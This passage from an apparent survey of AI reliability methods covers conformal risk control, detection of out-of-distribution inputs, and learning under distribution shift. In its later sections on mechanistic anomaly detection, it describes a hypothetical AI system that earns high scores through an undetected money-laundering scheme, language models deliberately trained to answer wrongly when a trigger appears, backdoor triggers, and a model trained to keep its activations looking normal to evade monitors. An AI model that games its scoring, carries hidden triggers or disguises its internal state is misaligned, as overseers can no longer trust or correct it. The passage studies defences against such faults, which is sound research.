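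Combining entropy with the classifier's score usually worked better than using either alone, and it helped most when the target error rate was low. On biomedical questions, thresholds on entropy alone could not bring an 8-billion-parameter model's error rate below 15% at any useful coverage. When Phillips and colleagues tuned these thresholds to a stricter target, the actual error rate was well above it, while the combined score came much closer. The combination helped less on the hardest set of medical questions, perhaps because the classifier is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong. The classifier also needs labelled training examples, and the study covered only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

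### Who decides which answers are right?

Every threshold in these studies depends on labels that mark answers as right or wrong. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the labels are unreliable. Their models translate questions such as "What is the weight of the youngest dog?" into SQL, a database query language. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and the confidence score was the share that returned the most common result. Conformal risk control then set a threshold so that at most 10% of all questions would receive a wrong answer.

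Researchers usually label an answer right if it returns the same result as a reference query on one example database. Two queries with different meanings can pass this test by coincidence. For example, a query meant to find the youngest dog's weight can leave out the condition that the pet is a dog and still return the right weight if the youngest pet is a dog. A stricter test runs both queries on dozens of databases and requires the results to match on all of them. On 508 questions and four models, the share of questions with a wrong answer was 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points higher under the stricter test than under the labels used to set the threshold.

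For two of the models, SQL experts then judged the answers without seeing either set of labels:

| Judge of correctness | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One database (used to set the threshold) | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The percentages are shares of all questions, so the error rates among answers were even higher. By the experts' judgement, about twice as many questions received a wrong answer as the threshold was supposed to allow. The stricter test's figure was too low for one model and too high for the other, so it was not a safe substitute for the experts either.

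One reason is that the reference queries contain mistakes. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so both tests mark the model's correct answer as wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query. An answer that repeats the reference query's mistake counts as right. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that the stricter test had accepted.

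The labels also affected which confidence score looked best. A score can group the 50 queries by their results on one database or on many. In all 16 comparisons, a score looked better when the labels came from the same databases as its groups. For XiYan-32B, grouping by many databases seemed to raise the AUROC by 8.3 points with the matching labels. With the experts' labels, the gain was 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

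The conformal risk control theorem held throughout, but it limited the share of questions that the single database would mark as wrong, which was not what users would care about. The study covers one family of test questions and models from one vendor, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks. SQL is also a favourable case, because two experts judging separately agreed 97.9% of the time on whether an answer was right. The charity in section 2 would first have to find advisers who agree on what counts as a wrong answer about its finances.

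## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The guarantees in the last section no longer hold when the inputs change. One safeguard is *out-of-distribution detection*, which flags inputs that look unlike the training data. It prevents failures only if the procedure fails mainly on unusual inputs, which is often not the case.

A detector of unusual inputs can flag safe situations and miss dangerous ones. For example, if a drone learned to fly in rooms full of grey pillars, the detector would stop it in an empty hall with bright pink walls, even though the hall contains nothing to hit. It would not stop the drone in a room of grey pillars, because the room looks ordinary, but the drone may crash there if one pillar hides another from its camera.

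### Predicting failures directly

Farid and colleagues, whose drone detector appeared in section 1, avoid this mismatch by training their detector on outcomes. They run the controller in many environments, record whether each run succeeds, and train a second network to predict failures from the camera images received so far. Any alarm during a successful run counts as a false alarm.

Successive camera images depend on one another, but each whole run counts as a single example, and the runs are independent if the environments are. This makes it possible to use a bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which covers predictors drawn at random from a probability distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of a wrong prediction in a new environment is at most

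error rate on the N training runs + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)),

where KL measures how far training has moved the distribution over predictors from one chosen beforehand. With 5,000 runs, δ = 1% and KL = 10, the second term is about 4.4 percentage points. A predictor that is wrong on 5% of the training runs would then be wrong on at most 9.4% of new ones.

This bound covers only the total error rate, which is a poor measure when failures are rare (section 1). Farid and colleagues therefore also bound a weighted sum of the share of failures missed and the share of successful runs interrupted. Bounding the sum also bounds each share. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a bound of 6%, the predictor misses at most 8.6% of failures and interrupts at most 20% of successful runs. In their experiments with a drone and a robot arm, the measured error rates were close to the bounds.

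The bounds hold only if new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. The predictor also needs examples of failures to learn from, which are unavailable for unforeseen situations. A detector for such situations has to learn from familiar inputs alone.

### Why no detector works for every kind of novelty

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect inputs unlike its training data. The algorithm trains only on labelled examples of familiar inputs, but an unknown share of the inputs in use is novel. It must produce a rule that classifies the familiar inputs and flags the novel ones. Fang and colleagues call the problem *learnable* if, for every pair of familiar and novel distributions in a stated collection, a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available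 rule as the training sample grows.

They found a condition that any learnable problem must meet. Write R_in(h) for the error rate of a rule h on familiar inputs, R_out(h) for its error rate on novel ones, and α for the share of novel inputs. For every α,

min [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h),

where each minimum is over all available rules. The right-hand side allows a different rule for each task, so the condition requires some single rule to be as good as the best at both.

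The condition fails when familiar and novel inputs overlap. Suppose a detector learns from photographs of dogs and must flag foxes, and a tenth of the photographs of each animal are so blurry that they could show either. The right-hand side is zero because never flagging gives no errors on dogs and always flagging gives none on foxes, but no single rule can classify all the blurry photographs correctly.

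More training data doesn't help, because the best rule depends on what share of the photographs in use show foxes, and the training photographs, all of dogs, give no information about that. If 10% show foxes, the best rule leaves the blurry photographs unflagged. If 90% do, it flags them. In both cases it gets 1% of all photographs wrong. A rule that flags a share s of the blurry photographs has an error rate 8s percentage points higher than the best rule's in the first case and 8(1 − s) points higher in the second, so the difference is at least 4 points in one of them.

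Detection can be impossible even without overlap. Imagine two worlds in which the familiar inputs are 20-digit numbers:

- In world A, every 20-digit number is familiar and equally common, and the novel inputs are negative numbers.
- In world B, the familiar inputs come from a secret random list of a trillion 20-digit numbers, and the novel inputs are 20-digit numbers that are not on the list.

In both worlds, a thousand training examples look like a thousand random numbers, almost certainly with no repeats. Nearly every 20-digit number the detector receives in use will be absent from the training examples. Suppose it accepts a share q of these unseen numbers, and half of all inputs in use are novel. In world A, it wrongly flags a share 1 − q of the familiar inputs, which is (1 − q)/2 of all inputs. In world B, it wrongly accepts a share q of the novel inputs, which is q/2 of all inputs.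 The two error rates add up to one half, so at least one is a quarter or more.

If the numbers can have any length, a larger training sample doesn't solve the problem, because the secret list can be longer too. Fang and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem of this kind for detectors of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extended it to all detectors in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showing that none can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α), which is a quarter when α is one half.

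For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. This helps little in practice because a finite number can still be enormous. If a small colour image is made up of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images.

### What further assumptions recover

Fang and colleagues' definition requires one sample size large enough for every pair of distributions in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri call this *uniform* learnability. They also consider a weaker, *non-uniform* version, in which the algorithm determines when it has enough examples. It always stops eventually, but no limit on the number of examples is known in advance.

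The weaker definition makes detection possible only in combination with some assumptions about the inputs. Suppose every novel input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a novel input, so its only errors are false alarms on familiar inputs more than τ from every example collected so far. It can measure how often these occur on fresh familiar inputs and keep collecting examples until they are rare enough.

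| Assumption, besides no overlap | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known minimum distance τ | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| Known limit on how sharply the density of familiar or of novel inputs varies | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| Familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| Familiar region is convex and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

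A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the region of familiar inputs is convex, the detector can accept everything inside the polygon spanned by its training examples. This fails if nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc, because new ones then fall just outside the polygon. Requiring the distribution of familiar inputs to have a density rules out such cases.

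Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that favourable properties of real data may explain why detectors often work in practice. On many benchmarks, for example, the novel images are clearly separated from the familiar ones. But to use the distance rule, an engineer has to know τ for inputs nobody has seen, and the number of examples the rule needs can grow exponentially with the number of measurements in each input.

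### PQ learning

Much stronger results are possible when the algorithm also receives a sample of the inputs met in use, even without their labels. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced *PQ learning* for this setting in 2020. P is the distribution of training inputs and Q the distribution of test inputs, meaning those met in use. The algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and returns a classifier that may decline to answer. As Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) put it in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, the classifier must satisfy two limits:

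- The chance that it answers an input from Q incorrectly is at most ε.
- The chance that it declines an input from P is at most ε.

The second limit rules out declining everything, and it caps the share of test inputs declined at ε plus the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of inputs. Suppose 90% of the test inputs resemble the training data and the other 10% are of an unknown kind. The distance is then at most 0.1, so with ε = 1% the classifier declines at most 11%. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the classifier doesn't have to flag every novel input and may answer those it can get right.

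PQ learning assumes that one unknown function from a known class determines the labels in both P and Q. Any function in the class that fits the training labels could be the true one. Declining every test input on which these functions disagree can mean declining far too many. Suppose the class consists of all functions that label every input 0 except at most one. If all the training labels are 0, any unseen input could be the exception, so the classifier would decline all of 1,000 new test inputs, even though answering 0 every time would cause at most one error.

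Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead give an error a cost of 1 and a refusal a smaller cost c. They choose the refusals that minimise the largest total cost under any function that fits the training data. With c = 0.1 in the example, answering everything costs at most 1 and declining everything costs 100, so the classifier answers. Given n training and n test inputs, the expected cost per test input is at most

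c × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With c = 0.1, a distance of 0.1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. A similar bound holds even if an attacker chooses some of the test inputs.

PQ learning limits errors and refusals separately, which is harder. The guarantee improves only with the square root of the sample size, so making it ten times as tight takes about a hundred times as much data. The computation can also be very slow. For linear rules with Gaussian training inputs, Goel and colleagues found the first PQ algorithm whose running time, for a fixed ε, grows only polynomially with the number of measurements in each input.

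### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

In *testable learning with distribution shift*, the algorithm receives the same two samples but makes one decision about the whole test distribution. It either rejects, or accepts and returns a classifier that answers every input. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), who introduced the idea in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, set two conditions:

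- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs from Q.
- **Completeness:** if P and Q are the same, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Consider points in a plane, where a straight line through the origin separates those labelled "yes" from those labelled "no". The training inputs form a round Gaussian cloud centred on the origin. The algorithm can proceed as follows:

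1. It estimates the line's angle from the labelled training points. Suppose the estimate is within 0.9 degrees of the truth.
2. It marks the area between the two most extreme lines that are still possible. This area consists of two thin wedges that meet at the origin and together take up 3.6 of the 360 degrees. Outside them, every possible line gives the same label, so the classifier must be right.
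3. It counts how many of 10,000 unlabelled test points lie in the wedges, and accepts if the share is at most 1.5%.

For any Q, if the algorithm accepts, then almost certainly fewer than 2% of inputs from Q lie in the wedges, so the classifier's error rate is below 2%. If Q is the same as P, the cloud is equally dense in every direction, so about 1% of the points lie in the wedges and the algorithm almost certainly accepts.

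This test responds to shifts that could cause errors and ignores others. The algorithm accepts when all the test points lie far from both the training data and the line, even though a detector of unusual inputs would flag every point. It rejects test points that crowd around the line, although each could easily have come from the training data.

Lines that don't pass through the origin are harder. When the line is far from the centre of the cloud, nearly all the training points have the same label, so it is hard to tell from them where the line is. For such cases, Klivans and colleagues compare the *moments* of the test and training inputs, which are the averages of their coordinates and of the coordinates' powers and products. If enough of these match, nearly all the test points must also be on the same side of the line, and the classifier can give them all the same label.

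Comparing moments can be too strict. The average of x⁴ is 3 for a standard bell curve, but a single stray value of 100 among 10,000 inputs raises it to about 10,000, and the algorithm would then reject the whole test set. Goel and colleagues replace this comparison with one that removes such outliers, and their algorithms accept shifts up to a distance proportional to ε.

### How far the theorems are from a large network

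The class of functions must be fixed in advance and contain one that fits the labels in both distributions well. Otherwise the guaranteed error rate includes a term proportional to the smallest combined error of any function in the class. Klivans and colleagues proved that this term is unavoidable. Unlabelled inputs don't show whether the correct labels have changed, so the tests above would not detect a bank changing its definition of fraud while its customers' transactions stay the same.

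The sample of test inputs also has to be large enough to rule out harmful distributions. Dughmi and Pour's *Relatively Smart* (2026) gives an example with a million possible inputs, all but a thousand of which have the same label. If every input is equally common, giving all of them the label of a single training example leads to an average error rate of about 0.2%. But the thousand exceptions might be far more common in use, and ruling that out takes on the order of a thousand unlabelled inputs.

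Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives, before any such sample exists. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of ordinary inputs into which an attacker can insert any number of others. If the algorithm is given the distribution of the ordinary inputs, the total number of wrong answers and needless refusals grows only logarithmically with the length of the stream. Without that distribution, the paper has algorithms only for some simple classes of functions. In its basic setting, the algorithm also receives the right answer after each input, which few deployed systems do.

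The bounds are uninformative for a large network. With a VC dimension of a million and 10,000 examples, the second term in Kalai and Kanade's bound is nearly 3,000, although the loss per input can never exceed 1. Their method also needs an exact search for the function that best fits a set of labels, which ordinary network training does not provide. For open-ended tasks such as financial advice, nobody has a class of functions known to contain the right answers.

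### SHIFT-JEV

Evidence about deployed networks therefore has to come from experiments. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. Their system estimates the risk that each choice is wrong and declines to answer when it exceeds a threshold, which they calibrate with Learn then Test from section 7. The system also uses the model's internal representation of the text to measure how far each input is from the training data.

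Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of two sizes three times each and tested every version on nine kinds of shifted input, for 27 tests per size. The goal was an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given.

| Risk score | Tests over the limit (0.6B / 4B) | Shifted inputs answered (0.6B / 4B) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's highest probability | 15 / 5 | 43% / 56% |
| Score learned from several uncertainty signals | 5 / 3 | 38% / 56% |
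| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 / 6 | 33% / 60% |

Distance from the training data was almost useless for predicting errors. Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50, the same as guessing, for the larger one. Scores based on the model's uncertainty reached 0.75 to 0.81. Across three target error rates, adding distance to the full system's risk score increased the total number of tests over the limit from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Saeed and colleagues explain that some unfamiliar tasks were easy, while the models gave confident wrong answers to some general-knowledge questions that resembled the training data.

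In one test, the correct option was removed from the list, so every remaining option was wrong. The text of the question stayed the same, so its distance from the training data did not change. The full system declined to answer only about 40% of these questions.

Distance was much better at showing that a stream of inputs had changed. After 200 ordinary inputs, Saeed and colleagues switched to a new subject or to requests that often matched none of the options. A detector based on distance detected 97% to 98% of these switches, usually within about a dozen inputs. It detected at most 1% of changes in how often each answer was the correct one, because each input still looked ordinary. A simple comparison of how often the model chose each answer detected 95% to 99% of those changes, but raised false alarms on 6% to 10% of unchanged streams. The changes that the distance detector missed were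 mostly harmless, since the fine-tuned models still got 87% to 91% of these inputs right.

An alarm is useful only if the response to it prevents errors. After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter threshold. On general-knowledge questions, this reduced the share of streams over the 10% limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

### A benchmark with graded shifts

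Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods that predict a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. They used seven engineering datasets and three levels of shift:

- With no shift, the ranges from conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset.
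- With a mild shift, in which the test inputs were skewed but still mostly overlapped the training data, the 11 methods that always answer averaged between 81% and 94%.
- With a hard shift, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, the same 11 methods averaged between 40% and 75%.

In one hard test, methods had to predict the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in the training data. Methods based on decision trees repeated the values they had learned at the edge of that data, and their predicted ranges contained the true value only 2% to 4% of the time. A Gaussian process predicts wider ranges for inputs further from the training data. In a test on ship engines, its ranges contained every true value but were twice as wide as the whole spread of values in the dataset.

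The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, can abstain. Like PQ learning, it uses unlabelled test inputs. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble those inputs, and abstains when too few do. Under hard shift, it abstained on 85% of inputs on average. It gave ranges on four datasets, and on three of them the ranges contained the true value 93% to 97% of the time. On the fourth, the concrete data, it gave ranges for only 3% of inputs, and a third of those ranges missed the true value.

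In one of the hard shifts, the inputs looked ordinary. An air-quality sensor calibrated on data from before December stayed in use through the winter. For each type of measurement, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, but the relation between the readings and the true carbon monoxide level had changed. From December to March, the Gaussian process's predicted ranges contained the true level only 69% to 74% of the time. Tests on data from before December had shown no sign of this drop.

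## Detecting abnormal computation inside the network

A network can produce an acceptable output for the wrong reason. Suppose an AI system manages a company's bank accounts, and a second program scores its transactions. In every case the developers have studied, the system scores well because it makes sensible financial decisions. Later, it scores well because it has set up a money-laundering scheme that the scoring program doesn't detect. If the request looked ordinary, a detector of unusual inputs would not flag it, and if the system was confident, it would not have abstained.

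*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which ARC proposed in 2022, compares how a network produces an output with how it produces outputs on trusted data. It flags outputs that look normal but arise for a different reason. The detector doesn't have to identify that reason, so it could be useful even for networks that nobody fully understands.

### What counts as a different reason

A *heuristic estimator* would make this idea precise. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value based only on those arguments. Unlike a proof checker, which can only accept or reject a proof, the estimator can also use arguments that fall short of proof.

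For example, an estimator might be used to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no information about particular digits, its best guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so it estimates the sum as 90. A proof that the digit for 101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for 102 is 4 then lowers it to 90. Given proofs for all 20 digits, the estimator returns the exact sum, 78.

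To detect anomalies in a network, one would use the estimator as follows:

1. Find a set of arguments Π about the network's structure from which the estimator predicts a low average loss on the trusted data. With no arguments, it should treat the network as if its weights were random and predict a high loss, so Π explains why the network does well.
2. Run the network on a new input and confirm that its loss is low there too.
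3. Have the estimator predict the loss on that input from Π alone.
4. Flag the input if the predicted loss is high. The reasons that explain good average performance then do not explain the good performance on this input.

Suppose Π describes how a classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. If the wings are hidden in a photograph and the classifier labels it correctly because of a chequered patch in one corner, nothing in Π accounts for the label, so the estimator predicts a high loss.

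The same estimator could be used for low probability estimation (section 6). When a fast network imitates a slow, trusted one, the estimator could also predict the slow network's answer from the fast network's internal computation. This prediction may differ from the fast network's answer if the reasons the two networks agree on the training data don't apply to a new input.

Nobody has built a satisfactory estimator. Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to formalise the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, and found problems with each. One natural way of combining arguments can return a negative estimate for a quantity that can't be negative, such as the number of ways to give each worker a job they are qualified for. It is also unclear what the estimator should return when an argument computes all the positive terms of a sum but none of the negative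 ones. Finding Π for a real network is also an open problem.

They therefore modelled a network's activations as a probability distribution, as in section 6. A Gaussian is far too simple to explain a network's behaviour in general, but it is enough to build a detector that raises an alarm when an input's activations are very unlikely under the Gaussian.

### Measuring distance from trusted readings

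Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested such a detector in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had deliberately made unreliable. They trained each model to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, prompts with Bob's name taught the model to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 12 + 14 = 36. They did this for 12 kinds of question and eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

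For each layer of a model, they trained a simple linear classifier to judge from the activations whether a statement was true. This gives one reading per layer. They then fitted a Gaussian to the readings from Alice's easy questions, since in practice people may be able to check only the easy cases. The anomaly score of a new input with readings x is its *Mahalanobis distance*,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

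where μ is the mean of the trusted readings and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. The score measures distance in standard deviations and allows for readings that usually rise and fall together. Suppose there are only two layers, whose trusted readings have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An input with readings of 2 and 2 has a distance of about 2.1. An input with readings of 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9, because the two layers hardly ever disagree like this.

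Such disagreements may explain how the unreliable models were detected. Mallen and colleagues found that readings from the middle layers usually tracked the right answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one, while readings from later layers sometimes matched the wrong answer.

The test was to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's without having seen hard questions from either. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of linear classifier. It was close to 1 on most kinds of question, but only 0.69 to 0.90 on questions about capital cities, school science and the authors of books. On these, the models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice, so there was less abnormal behaviour to detect.

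AUROC also doesn't require choosing a threshold, which would be hard here. A threshold that raises false alarms on 5% of Alice's easy questions might raise them on a much larger share of her hard ones, where the model is just as honest but its readings differ. The name Bob never appears in the trusted examples, so part of the score could come from the unfamiliar word, although the detector receives only each layer's estimate of whether the statement is true.

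### Comparing how inputs respond to changed weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that does not use activations. If a network processes two inputs with the same internal mechanisms, a small change to its weights should affect its performance on both in a similar way. Statisticians measure such links with *influence functions*, originally used to estimate how much each training example affects a model.

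The method makes a long series of small random changes to the network's weights, keeping the weights close to their trained values. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. It measures loss against the unchanged network's answer, so it needs no labels. It then computes the correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs, and flags the new input if the correlation is low.

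The following invented figures show the idea for five altered copies of an aeroplane classifier:

| Altered copy | Loss on trusted photo | Loss on photo A | Loss on photo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Photo A has a correlation of 1 with the trusted photo, so the network probably recognises both by the same features. Photo B has a correlation of 0, so the method flags it, even though the original network may have labelled it "aeroplane" with equal confidence.

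An approximate formula suggests when this should work. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on input z, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The covariance between the losses on z and z′ is then roughly

g(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(z′),

where H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the weights wander. Changing the weights in a "sharp" direction quickly damages ordinary performance, and changing them in a "flat" direction barely affects it. A fault that leaves ordinary performance intact should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. If ordinary processing depends only on sharp directions and the fault only on flat ones, the covariance is zero.

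In practice the two overlap. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked a network of about 12,500 parameters that reads handwritten digits. Accounting for 90% of the gradient took 208 directions on clean images and 1,605 on images that triggered a fault. For detection to succeed, a key quantity must exceed 1, and it was only slightly higher, at 1.15. They caution that larger networks may behave differently.

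### How well the influence method detects planted faults

Researchers cannot reliably produce natural examples of abnormal reasoning, so most tests use planted faults, usually called backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular signal, the *trigger*.

For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their method with seven existing defences on 25 combinations of image set and trigger type, with the fault planted through 5% of the training images. They scored each defence by

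(drop in the fault's success rate − drop in ordinary accuracy + 1)/2,

so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one can approach 1. The best version of their method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence 0.83. A version that waits until it can compare all the test images with one another averaged 0.97. These are optimistic figures for use in practice, because they chose each detector's threshold to give the best possible score.

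The method was less reliable than its averages suggest. Each of its three immediate versions did best on at least one of the four image sets, and a user would not know beforehand which to choose. For one trigger type on the Tiny-ImageNet images, two of the three scored 0.50, no better than using no defence, while an existing defence scored 0.999. When the fault came from only 0.1% of the training images, the best immediate version averaged 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. The scoring formula may account for part of that drop, because a defence has little to prevent when the fault rarely works.

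For language models, the comparison was with four detectors that examine activations, including Mahalanobis distance. The trigger was either a fixed marker in the prompt or a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROC:

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, marker | 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
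| Gemma 2 2B, marker | 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, marker | 1,024 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, marker | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, profession | 16,384 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.982 |

Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing when the model had to infer the user's profession. On a model trained to keep its activations looking normal, the activation detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91, and the influence method scored 1.00. All these figures exclude inputs on which the model did not behave as its trainers intended, so they cover only clear cases.

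The method is slow. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it took about 12 seconds per input, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it took 26 seconds. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a fast detector on every input and using their method to check its alarms. This second check would be valuable because they mention 5% of good outputs as a possible false-alarm rate, and at that rate false alarms would far outnumber real ones if anomalies were as rare as the failures in section 1.

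Detecting abnormal computation also requires inputs on which the network is known to work normally, and correct outputs are not enough to show that. As few as 50 trusted images gave good results in one test. But when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for one version and from 0.997 to 0.88 for another, because the examples of normal behavior then included the fault.

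### A game between an attacker and a detector

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell some altered models from clean ones, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. A detector that runs while the model is in use has an easier task, however, because it only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this task as a game:

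1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the detector receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The detector has to tell which.

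The class is *defendable* if some detector wins with high probability against every attacker. The detector can examine the function it receives and run it on further random inputs.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an f that answers 1 on the trigger and an f\* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the detector would receive a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input, so it could only guess which function it had.

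With unlimited computing time, the best detector's chance of losing is proportional to d × ε, up to a maximum of one half, where d is the VC dimension of the class (section 8). Christiano and colleagues prove this with a detector that relearns the function from scratch. It draws a sample of random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses that sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the function's answer.

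Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. A sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most an 18% chance of containing any input on which f and f\* differ, so most of the votes come from samples on which they agree. By the paper's bound of 3d divided by the sample size, the detector loses at most about 1.5% of games, given enough votes. If ε were one in a thousand, the theorem would not guarantee anything better than random guessing.

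In general, this detector takes exponential time. If the class can be learned quickly, a detector can use the fast learner to run quickly too. For the class of all Boolean circuits of moderate size, cryptographic assumptions rule out a fast detector even in this game.

Detection can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input's binary digits, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose every input is equally likely, a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The detector follows the suspicious input to its leaf and raises an alarm if the path includes 20 or more tests.

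This works because inputs rarely reach deep leaves. If the trigger passes through a questions in f and b in f\*, f and f\* also differ on every input that gives the same answers to all those questions. Such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40, and at least one of the two leaves is 20 or more questions deep. But a random input reaches such a leaf in f with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%. The trigger is also random, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in f\*. The detector therefore misses at most about 0.1% of triggers and raises false alarms on at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs. It evaluates the tree only once, whereas learning the tree would take many examples.

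The test uses the path the tree took to its answer, which makes it a simple, provable case of mechanistic anomaly detection. Extending it to other kinds of function may be hard. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that has a fault on a single input, although only common patterns occur at each step. A detector that checks each step for rare events would miss that fault unless it first rewrote the formula.

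### Removing a fault without finding it

Some methods make a hidden fault harmless without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 17 + 25, the method picks a random number, say 40. It uses the program to add 40 to 17, which gives 57, and to subtract 40 from 25, which gives 85 modulo 100. It then uses the program to add 57 and 85, which gives 42. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. This works even though the program may always be wrong on 17 + 25, because the method almost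 never uses the program to add those two numbers directly.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true values are close to a linear function of the input. To get an answer for an input x, the method chooses two other points on a straight line with x so that each, taken alone, has the same distribution as an ordinary input. The model is therefore probably accurate at both points. The method fits a line to the model's answers at these points and extends it to estimate the value at x. It repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates.

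The resulting bound holds for every input, including one an attacker has chosen, with a probability of failure that shrinks rapidly with more repetitions. The method thus turns good average performance into a worst-case guarantee for the whole system. The number of model runs doesn't depend on the number of measurements, and the method needs no new labelled data.

The guaranteed error bound is much looser than the model's error on ordinary inputs. With 100 measurements, the model must be within 1/2,000 of the true value on nearly all ordinary inputs to keep the answer within 1 of a clean reference value. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and some Boolean functions, but the permitted error shrinks quickly as the polynomial's degree rises.

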